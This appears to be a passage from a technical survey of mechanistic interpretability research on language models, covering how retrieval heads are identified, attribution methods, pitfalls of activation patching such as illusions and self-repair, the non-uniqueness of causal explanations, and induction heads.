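Work on retrieval heads, which bring information from distant context to the point where the model needs it, shows the extent to which attention weights can indicate what information is transferred. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by repeating the needle. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. They ran about 600 tests per model, combining three sets of needles and texts, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten insertion points.

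At each step of the answer, they checked which token each head attended to most. If that token was in the needle and was the same as the token the model was generating, they counted it as copied by the head. A head's score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copied:

$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g<sub>h</sub>* is the set that head *h* copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over all tests and called it a retrieval head if the average was above 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

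When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less harm. When only the strongest heads were masked, a model often gave part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park. When more were masked, it made up an answer, such as a trip to the beach. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking the heads also reduced F1 scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, but hardly changed scores on questions that the model answered directly from training.

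The masking results show that many of these heads matter, but the score doesn't use value vectors. A head that attends to "sandwich" while the model writes "sandwich" gets credit for supplying the word, although another head may have done so. On the box prompt, a head that takes "key" from the full stop at token 7 would get no credit.

### Different scores find different heads

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that the attended token match the output. Using 70 examples from a realistic question-answering task, they measured each head's attention from the words of a question to the passages that contain the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, only eight of the top 32 heads by this score were also in the top 32 by the copy-based score. Masking the top 32 by the new score made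 the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 by the copy-based score did far less damage, even though the copy-based heads were found using the needle test. This shows that attention can be a good guide to important heads if the score measures attention to the right thing.

Other comparisons also found little overlap. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) used a third method to select eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B. None was among the top eight copy-based heads, and three were among the top eight query-focused heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared two detection methods and found that both selected 22% of the heads chosen by either method in a Qwen model, and 47% in an OLMo model. The number of heads also changed with the threshold and the length of the text. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension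 via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that question answering and summarisation involve partly different heads. A count of a model's retrieval heads therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

The active heads change from one generated token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copy-based test at every step. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads passed the test at each step, but 238 passed it at least once. Wu and colleagues had already seen part of this pattern in a version of Llama 2 7B, where 12 heads were active in every context they tried and weaker ones were active only for certain words.

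Lin and colleagues then ran each step twice, first to find which heads were copying and then to regenerate the token with those heads masked. This damaged needle retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads from a fixed list. In a test that masked increasing numbers of active heads, accuracy fell from 1 to 0 by 20 heads, although several heads from the fixed list became active in their place. The changing set has an advantage in this comparison because the first run reveals which token the model is about to produce and which heads are attending to it. Still, a fixed list clearly misses many heads that matter on particular tokens.

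The findings also do not always transfer between models. Wu and colleagues found that scores correlated above 0.8 between a model and versions trained further from it, but below 0.1 between model families. The low correlation between families is hard to interpret because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily in each separately trained model. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the effects of removing heads. They selected query-focused heads for each of eight tasks, such as extracting a fact from a company's annual report, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then removed the heads selected for one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

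Within a model, heads selected for one task often mattered for the others. The damage from removing a given task's heads in one model only weakly predicted the damage in another, with R² values (the share of variation predicted) of 0.02 to 0.15. The models were somewhat more similar in which tasks suffered, with values of 0.18 to 0.59. Anand and colleagues also restored the selected heads' original outputs, which recovered a substantial to nearly complete share of the answer's lost log-probability, while restoring random or low-ranked heads did not. This is direct evidence that these heads' outputs carry information the answer depends on.

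### Scoring heads by what they write

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, built a score from the output-value circuit. They tested it on NoLiMa, a needle test where the question and needle share few words, so the model has to use the needle's meaning. In one example, the answer is "Yuki" but the relevant phrase in the needle is "Eiffel Tower". A head with a weight of 0.30 on that phrase may add almost nothing to the logit for "Yuki", while one with a weight of 0.08 adds 1.3. The first head would still rank higher on a score based on attention.

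The method, LOCOS, computes the contribution *c<sub>tj</sub>* from the formula above for each source position *j* at each step *t* where the model produces a correct answer token. It adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts those from the rest of the text, scaled to the same length:

$$S_t=\sum_{j\in\text{needle}}c_{tj}-\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\notin\text{needle}}c_{tj}$$

The needle has *n* tokens and the whole context has *N*. A head's final score is its average over all these steps. The subtraction removes heads that raise the answer's score regardless of where they attend, for example because the answer is a common word.

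To test the selected heads, Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with its average query, so that its attention could no longer adapt to the question. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches the correct answer, from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| How the 50 ablated heads were selected | ROUGE-L on NoLiMa |
|---|---|
| No heads ablated | 0.401 |
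| Copy-based score, from NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Copy-based score, from ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with the rest of the text | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Across six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, ablating 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in five and to about 0.1 in the sixth.

The fourth row is a control that uses the same comparison between needle and surrounding text as LOCOS but replaces each contribution with the attention weight alone. On Qwen3-8B, it achieves more than half of LOCOS's improvement over the copy-based score from NoLiMa, so the output-value circuit does not account for all of LOCOS's advantage. The two methods performed similarly on two of the six models. On Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads selected by attention weight alone did more damage, lowering ROUGE-L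 to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Including what a head writes made the selection more reliable across models, though not better in every one.

LOCOS selects heads that raise the score of the right answer, so Gema and colleagues tested whether removing any such heads would hurt performance. They ablated heads that also contribute strongly to the answer, but mainly from text outside the needle, and this had about as little effect as ablating random heads. Removing the LOCOS heads left arithmetic and questions about well-known facts near their normal accuracy, but it harmed word-for-word needle retrieval in five of the six models, so many of these heads serve both kinds of retrieval.

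The selected heads also mattered on two tasks that Gema and colleagues had not used to find them. MuSiQue asks questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong requires following an object as characters move it around in a long story. On Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 LOCOS heads reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Results for other models were mixed, and ablating LOCOS heads reduced accuracy the most in only six of the 12 combinations of model and task. On MuSiQue, ablating the copy-based heads had a larger effect in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, possibly because the task involves a lot of literal copying.

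LOCOS counts only what a head adds directly to the final scores, so it can miss a head whose effect passes through later layers. When Gema and colleagues checked two models with activation patching, the two methods shared only two or three of their top ten heads. They regard the LOCOS heads as important as a group, but not necessarily individually.

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, compared where attention heads attend with what information they output, using four models that take both images and text. The models saw several images and had to choose a caption for the one that contained, for example, a zebra. Park and colleagues measured whether each head attended most to the right image. They also trained a small classifier to identify the right image from the head's output. The top 100 heads by each measure had only 35 to 47 heads in common.

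They then set heads' outputs to zero while the models answered questions such as whether the image with a sofa also contained a bottle. Removing heads that ranked highly on both measures reduced accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that only attended to the right image had a modest, less consistent effect, and removing those that ranked highly only on output did little more harm than removing random heads. The output measure is a kind of probe, so the last result resembles the bracket experiments, where a classifier could read information that the model did not use. Selecting the right source and passing on information about it both appear to matter, at least for this task.

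### Splitting the answer into contributions

LOCOS is an application of a more general method, direct logit attribution, which splits a token's score into the contributions of single components:

$$\text{score}(y)=\sum_k c_k\cdot u_y$$

Here *c<sub>k</sub>* is the vector that component *k* added at the last position, adjusted for the final normalisation. Suppose the score for "key" on the box prompt exceeds the score for "coin" by 4. A head that attends to token 7 might account for +3, the MLP layers for +1.5 and another head for −0.5. Unlike recovery values from patching, these numbers add up to the total difference.

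The method does not measure indirect effects. If an earlier head copied "key" from token 6 to token 7 but added nothing at token 19, the method attributes all of its influence to the later head that fetched the copy.

Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes (2024) trace contributions backwards from the last position. The method measures how much each component and earlier position contributed to a vector, then repeats this for the vectors those contributions came from, until it reaches the input tokens. On the box prompt, it could follow "key" from token 19 back to token 7 and then to token 6. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) point out in *Every Component is a Lookup* that the method measures only the size of contributions, so it can't distinguish a head that lowers the score for "key" from one that raises it. They also note that it follows only the values and takes the attention weights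 as given.

Attribution graphs use finer units than heads and layers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* how their team at Anthropic first built them. A trained substitute called a transcoder replaces the model's MLP layers and computes its output using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The graph's nodes are the features active on a particular prompt, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

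To calculate the edges, the method freezes the attention weights at their values on that prompt. With the weights fixed, attention only multiplies vectors by constants and adds them up, so the method can compute the contributions between features exactly. The graph describes the model only as well as the transcoder approximates it, and error nodes represent whatever the features fail to reproduce.

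### Why the head attended there

A graph that freezes attention weights leaves out why a head attends to one token rather than another. Suppose a head at token 19 gives token 6 a weight of 0.8, and token 6 would add 5 to the score for "key" at full weight. The graph correctly shows a contribution of 4 from token 6. But the head may have attended to token 6 rather than token 13 because token 16, in the last sentence, is "red". If token 16 were "blue", the weight would move to token 13 and the model would answer "coin". The graph gives token 16 no credit for this effect on the attention weights.

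Kamath and colleagues encountered this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer in the original graph showed only that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

Their solution, query-key attribution, breaks down the attention score before the softmax. That score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one that attends and the one that it attends to. If each is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

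$$x_iW_QW_K^{\top}x_j^{\top}=\sum_{m,n}f_m\,W_QW_K^{\top}g_n^{\top}$$

The vectors *f<sub>m</sub>* are features at the attending position, and *g<sub>n</sub>* are features at the attended position. The sums also include a constant term and the part of each residual stream that no feature explains. On the box prompt, a large term might pair a feature for "asking about the red box" at token 19 with a feature for "in the red box" at token 6.

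The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express an activation as a sum of a few features. Kamath and colleagues trained one on the residual stream at each layer. They also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph to identify the heads whose attention needed explaining.

In one example, the earlier graphs did not explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer received strong input from the word "banana", and the small differences in that input did not account for the opposite answers. The two cases differed in which heads carried the input. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another group did so when the colour did not fit. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raised the attention scores of the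 first group and lowered those of the second, while "banana" and "red" had the reverse effect.

Kamath and colleagues then intervened on the yellow version by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one only in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". In this case, selecting where to attend was the main step of the computation.

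Query-key attribution explains a position's score before the softmax, not its final attention weight. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a position may get a high weight because the others scored poorly. The method calculates scores for all positions, but a researcher has to search by hand for the features that lowered the other positions' scores. Some common ways of encoding position also affect attention without appearing in the residual stream. The explanation also stops wherever the features leave too much unexplained. Kamath and colleagues found that heads attended to the right option in a multiple-choice question because of a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid much of how the model had computed that feature.

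### Tracing queries, keys and values together

Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, addresses the same problem without trained features. It starts with direct logit attribution and passes each component's credit backwards. When it reaches an attention head, it sends credit through the value, to whatever supplied the content, and through the query and key, to whatever made the head attend there. It treats MLP layers similarly, as lookups with their own keys and values. From a single run of the model, it produces a list of paths from the input tokens to the answer, each with positive or negative credit.

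The test task was to complete sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice". Earlier research had identified the heads in GPT-2 small that do this. Some detect that "Bob" occurs twice, others use this to suppress "Bob", and a third group copies the remaining name. The best-performing version of UNPACK, which follows all three routes, gave the right name more credit than any other token on 97 of 100 prompts. The corresponding version that follows only the keys did so on 21.

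A high ranking for "Alice" could result from copying alone, so Chen and colleagues also traced the score for "Bob" relative to "Alice". The first "Bob" received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second received 7.3%. In control sentences without a repeated name, a name in the second position received 23.9% of the credit for its own score. This matches the earlier finding that the second "Bob" triggers the suppression. The same pattern appeared in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

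UNPACK by convention divides credit equally between queries, keys and values, so the size of a token's credit does not measure how much the selection mattered compared with the content. Long chains through MLP layers and early heads also add up to large totals because there are so many of them. Chen and colleagues recovered the known connections between heads by looking only at the route that earlier research had identified, which would be harder on a task nobody has studied. UNPACK also changes nothing in the model, so it describes how one answer came about but does not test what would have happened if any part had been different.

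## When an intervention misleads about the normal mechanism

A researcher might patch token 7 of the box prompt and see the answer change from "ring" to "key". It is tempting to conclude that token 7 carries the fact about the red box whenever the model reads this prompt, and that the model relies on it. The experiment supports that conclusion only if four other things are true:

1. The patch changed the information about the box and nothing else.
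2. The patched activation is one that the model could produce on ordinary text.
3. The other components behaved as they normally do.
4. No different mechanism would have given the same results.

Researchers have found cases where each of these fails although the experiment seems to succeed.

### Changing only the intended information

Replacing "key" with "ring" leaves a normal sentence. Adding random noise to the vector for "key" also removes the word, but it gives the model an input unlike any text from training. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in GPT-2 small on the Alice-and-Bob sentences, where the answer is the name that occurs only once. Attention heads called name movers copy this name and normally give it an average attention weight of 0.58. When the second "Bob" was replaced with "Alice", these heads behaved the same way with the two names exchanged. When noise was added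 to the second "Bob" instead, they split their attention, 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the outputs of the earlier heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This gave a recovery of 1.04 after the replacement but only 0.49 after the noise, so the noise had evidently damaged more than the information about which name occurs twice.

The choice of which word to alter also matters. Altering the second "Bob" failed to reveal most of the three name movers, while altering both names in the first sentence revealed all three with almost every method. The choice of metric matters as well. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the right name's score, and patching should show their negative effect. But the replacement had already reduced the right name's average probability to 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most that amount, and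 measuring probability missed one of the two heads. The logit difference has no such floor and revealed both.

Corrupting a prompt may also fail to remove the information, because models can repair damaged text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts for five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but left the answer intact. They also trained small attention-only transformers on undamaged number sequences, and these models still continued some damaged sequences correctly. They then patched clean activations into the damaged runs. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, patches at damaged positions changed the right answer's score about 20 times as much as patches at undamaged positions. By the fourth or fifth layer, patches at undamaged positions had the larger effect. The pretrained models showed the same pattern.

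A patch at an undamaged position in a later layer therefore supplies a missing fact and also overwrites whatever the model has already computed from the damaged text. Replacing "key" with "ring" largely avoids this problem, because the altered prompt contains no damage for the model to repair. Zhang and Nanda recommend such replacements wherever a suitable word exists.

### Activations the model would not normally produce

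Many experiments patch only part of an activation, because a fact may occupy a single direction among hundreds. To patch from run *A* into run *B* along a direction *v* of length 1, the researcher computes

$$h_B'=h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a common way to find *v*. It uses gradient descent to adjust the direction until patching along it produces the desired output.

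*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an intervention can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals *x*. The third unit carries the signal, since the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0.

If we patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred the input, but it didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output. Instead, it used the difference in the first unit to activate the second, which no real input activates.

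Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They then measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

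| Patched at the last token | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that it ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

Later computation reads the part of the MLP direction that the layer's output matrix passes on, and the part of the residual stream direction that the name movers use in their queries. Without the remaining part, the residual stream direction works almost as well, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a more effective MLP direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. They also showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one such direction, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers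 where tracing did not detect them.

Several of the researchers behind DAS rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to the third unit of the small network, which both sides agree carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect it. Patching only the second part from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the right direction also loses 80% of its effect and fails the test. They also noted that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they would call a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider a shift of nearly half the logit difference large for one component, because several components usually contribute to the behavior.

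The reply shows that splitting a direction is not a reliable test by itself, but it does not explain the −8% in the table. Copying everything the MLP normally computes about the other sentence did not move the answer towards the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues accept an equivalent description, in which two parts of the MLP both encode the order of the names and cancel each other out. But they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

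Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalize the comparison with the whole activation in *Whose Effect Is It?* by proving that the effects of its perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. If a learned direction moves the answer by 3 and the whole activation moves it by 1, the remaining directions must move it by about −2. In Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as switching the entire input did. The excess came largely from the training objective, which rewarded ever larger effects. Training directions to match the effect of switching the input removed most of it. By this standard, the effect of the residual-stream direction in the table is also somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation.

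Interventions that don't use learned directions can also produce unnatural activations. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. If a model's activations fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention and found such departures in all of them. Some departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate pathways that are inactive on normal inputs. Adding a training penalty that pulls patched activations towards natural ones reduced the departures, and did not reduce accuracy on a model with 7 billion parameters.

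In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches worked through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) created cases with a known answer by adding such pathways to four pretrained models. The added pathways did nothing on any benchmark prompt but could fire when an intervention pushed later activations outside their usual range. Switching them off showed which of 1.4 million interventions had depended on them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through the three most visible kinds of pathway, which suggests that its optimisation selects for them.

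Liu and Chen then compared detectors by how often each ranks a patch that succeeds through a hidden pathway above one that succeeds genuinely. Guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural one scored 0.21 to 0.46, so the misleading patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Their own test repeats the intervention while keeping every later MLP unit within its usual range for that answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored at least 0.82 when the pathway drove single units out of range. When each unit stayed in range and only the combination of values was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

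In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range units. The figure was about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B on a verb-agreement task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the direction that actually carries the information. This problem may therefore be rare in ordinary patches, although the test could miss pathways whose units all stay within range.

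### When the rest of the model compensates

Removing a component can change what later components do. If they make up for part of the loss, researchers call it self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this effect, called self-repair, in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the removed head's direct contribution.

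Perhaps 30% of the repair happens without any attention head or MLP changing its output. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so this factor shrinks and the remaining contributions are scaled up.

Self-repair can hide much of the effect of removing the name movers in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the name movers together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

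Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and after removing the name movers. The heads whose effect grows most are the likely backups. This increase ranked a known backup above another head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed on the intact model alone. The method needs a known set of primary heads, so it can only complete an existing trace.

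Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare the problem to two people throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so the bottle still breaks if Suzy's throw is removed. In GPT-2 small, patching the backup heads alone had an effect of 0.74 and patching the name movers had only 0.14, which puts the two groups in the wrong order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrected this by pinning varying sets of later components to their normal values so that those components could not compensate. The name movers then scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. However, pinning combines activations from different runs, which can create a state that no single input would produce.

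Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of the signal in these neurons, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict), and measured how much each later unit *r* contributed to the right verdict:

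$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A unit with a negative γ offsets the signal. For example, a unit with an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −3 contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 when the signal is removed. Ablating the signal would make the unit appear to start compensating for the loss, although it follows the same rule in both cases.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the names task fitted the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This conflicts with the description of the backups as dormant, at least for those heads. The evidence for the larger models is narrower because their units came from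 a list chosen for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsity.

The dispute affects how to read a trace. An account of ordinary runs should include a counterweight, which is part of the normal mechanism, but not a dormant backup. On either view, the drop after a single ablation underestimates the ablated component's contribution.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even flawless interventions may fit more than one account of what a model computes. Researchers often state such accounts as causal abstractions, which pair a simple algorithm with a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. For the box prompt, the algorithm might read the colour in the last sentence and then look up the object that goes with it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a condition for a network *L*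 to implement an algorithm *H*:

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(L_i)\big)=\text{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here *i* is an intervention on the network, ω translates it into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting activations into values of the algorithm's variables. If a researcher overwrites the activations that stand for "red" with those for "blue", the network must answer "coin", as the algorithm does when its colour variable is "blue".

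The condition is strict only if the mapping is restricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, an arbitrarily complex mapping can match any network to any algorithm. A perfect match would then not be evidence that the network uses that algorithm. Most studies avoid this problem by using linear mappings, which assumes that networks encode information linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for a better match.

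Limits on the mapping do not guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. Many different parts of the network could do this perfectly on their own, and a single part often had several valid interpretations. Starting instead from candidate algorithms, they found two that matched the network perfectly under intervention, each at several locations. This last result matters most for tracing, because it means that a perfect match does not establish where the network holds a variable.

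In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for alternatives in three pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons for each question and set them to the values they take when the model answers only the first step. In 26 of 32 cases, the model then began its answer with the intermediate result, such as "Simba". Randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

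Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer the intermediate result, while Gemma-3-1B took seven and Llama-3.2-1B took eight. The full group had this effect in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer. However, the neurons' effects were roughly additive, so two such subsets may be parts of one distributed mechanism, each large enough to change the answer, rather than two separate mechanisms.

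The worry that mappings are too permissive arose earlier in philosophical debates about whether brains compute. Early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if its states map onto the computation's states. A series of objections convinced many that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues accept that the mapping needs limits and argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guide to them. For example, changing the prompts would distinguish a model that selects the object by its box from one that always copies the first object.

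Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If a researcher only wants to predict or control the output, several explanations may work equally well. But a researcher who claims that the model stores the fact about the red box at token 7, and not at token 6, needs evidence against token 6.

### Checks that strengthen a tracing claim

No single check covers all four assumptions. The easiest is to repeat the intervention on random components, but random heads or neurons often have almost no effect, so finding a larger effect than theirs is weak evidence. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control: from 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage from removing them, and in how much removing them shifted the model's output. When they ran their search for backups with these sets in place of the name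 movers, it scored about 0.40, below chance. The backups are therefore specific to the name movers rather than a response to any damage of that size.

Patching in both directions tests for sufficiency and necessity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine the two results into a score close to the smaller of the two, so a set of heads has to pass both tests to rank highly.

Joint ablation, such as removing both copies of the fact at tokens 6 and 7, is the main safeguard against backups. Larger models have too many combinations of heads to try them all, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a search that starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them. This gave better results than training on one head at a time in every model they tested. A large joint effect may still come from general damage, so one of their measures subtracts the harm that removing the same heads does to other tasks.

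Replacement values should come from real runs on comparable prompts. In Yavuz's experiment with questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced Qwen3-0.6B's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they apparently supplied a constant signal that the model needs, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. For an intervention on a learned direction, a natural comparison is patching the whole activation at the same place.

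Finally, a researcher should choose the components or directions on one set of prompts and test them on another. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, and found that DAS can overfit when its training data contain only a few names. For the two-step questions, Yavuz's groups of neurons still worked on rephrasings but had much weaker effects on other questions, as expected if they carried specific content. Setting the neurons from the capital-city test to zero still reduced the preference for the right answer by 24% on ten new questions. Success on new prompts therefore shows that an effect is general, but not that it involves the fact in question.

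## How a model selects the right item from its context

Retrieval heads can bring "key" from the first sentence of the box prompt to token 19, but the prompt also contains "coin". Both objects follow the words "holds a", so the model cannot distinguish them by their neighbouring words. It has to use the colour of the box, which appears four tokens before the object.

### Induction heads

The best-understood circuit for finding an item in context handles a simple case, in which the model repeats whatever followed the current word earlier in the text. The circuit needs attention heads in two different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the word there. In the later layer, an induction head uses this information to attend to positions whose preceding word matches the current one, and it copies the word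 at those positions into the prediction.

At token 16 of the box prompt, "red", an induction head would attend to token 3, because that token also follows "red", and would correctly predict "box". At token 19, "a", both "key" and "coin" would match, because each follows an earlier "a", and nothing in this simple circuit favours either.

Researchers detect induction heads with a method from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They give the model a random sequence twice in a row, so that knowledge from training cannot help. If 32 random tokens repeat, position 40 holds the same token as position 8, and an induction head at position 40 attends to position 9. Induction heads appear during training at about the same time as prediction error drops sharply. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that many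 researchers have taken this timing as evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning more broadly, meaning a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt without any change to its weights.

### The dispute over in-context representations

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, reported what looked like a much richer kind of memory. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk over the grid, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before, but not the grid itself. They averaged the activations for each word over a recent stretch of the walk and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk grew longer, the points came to form the grid. Shortly afterwards, the model's accuracy, measured as the total probability it gave to valid next words,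 began to rise rapidly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid and that this enables it to do the task.

They had considered copying as an explanation. If a model could continue correctly from any word it had seen once, its expected accuracy after *l* words, drawn at random from *n*, would be

$$p=1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

Neither this curve nor a similar one for words seen twice fitted the results. But both curves assume perfect copying after a word has appeared once or twice, so the poor fit doesn't rule out a copying circuit that becomes more reliable with more examples.

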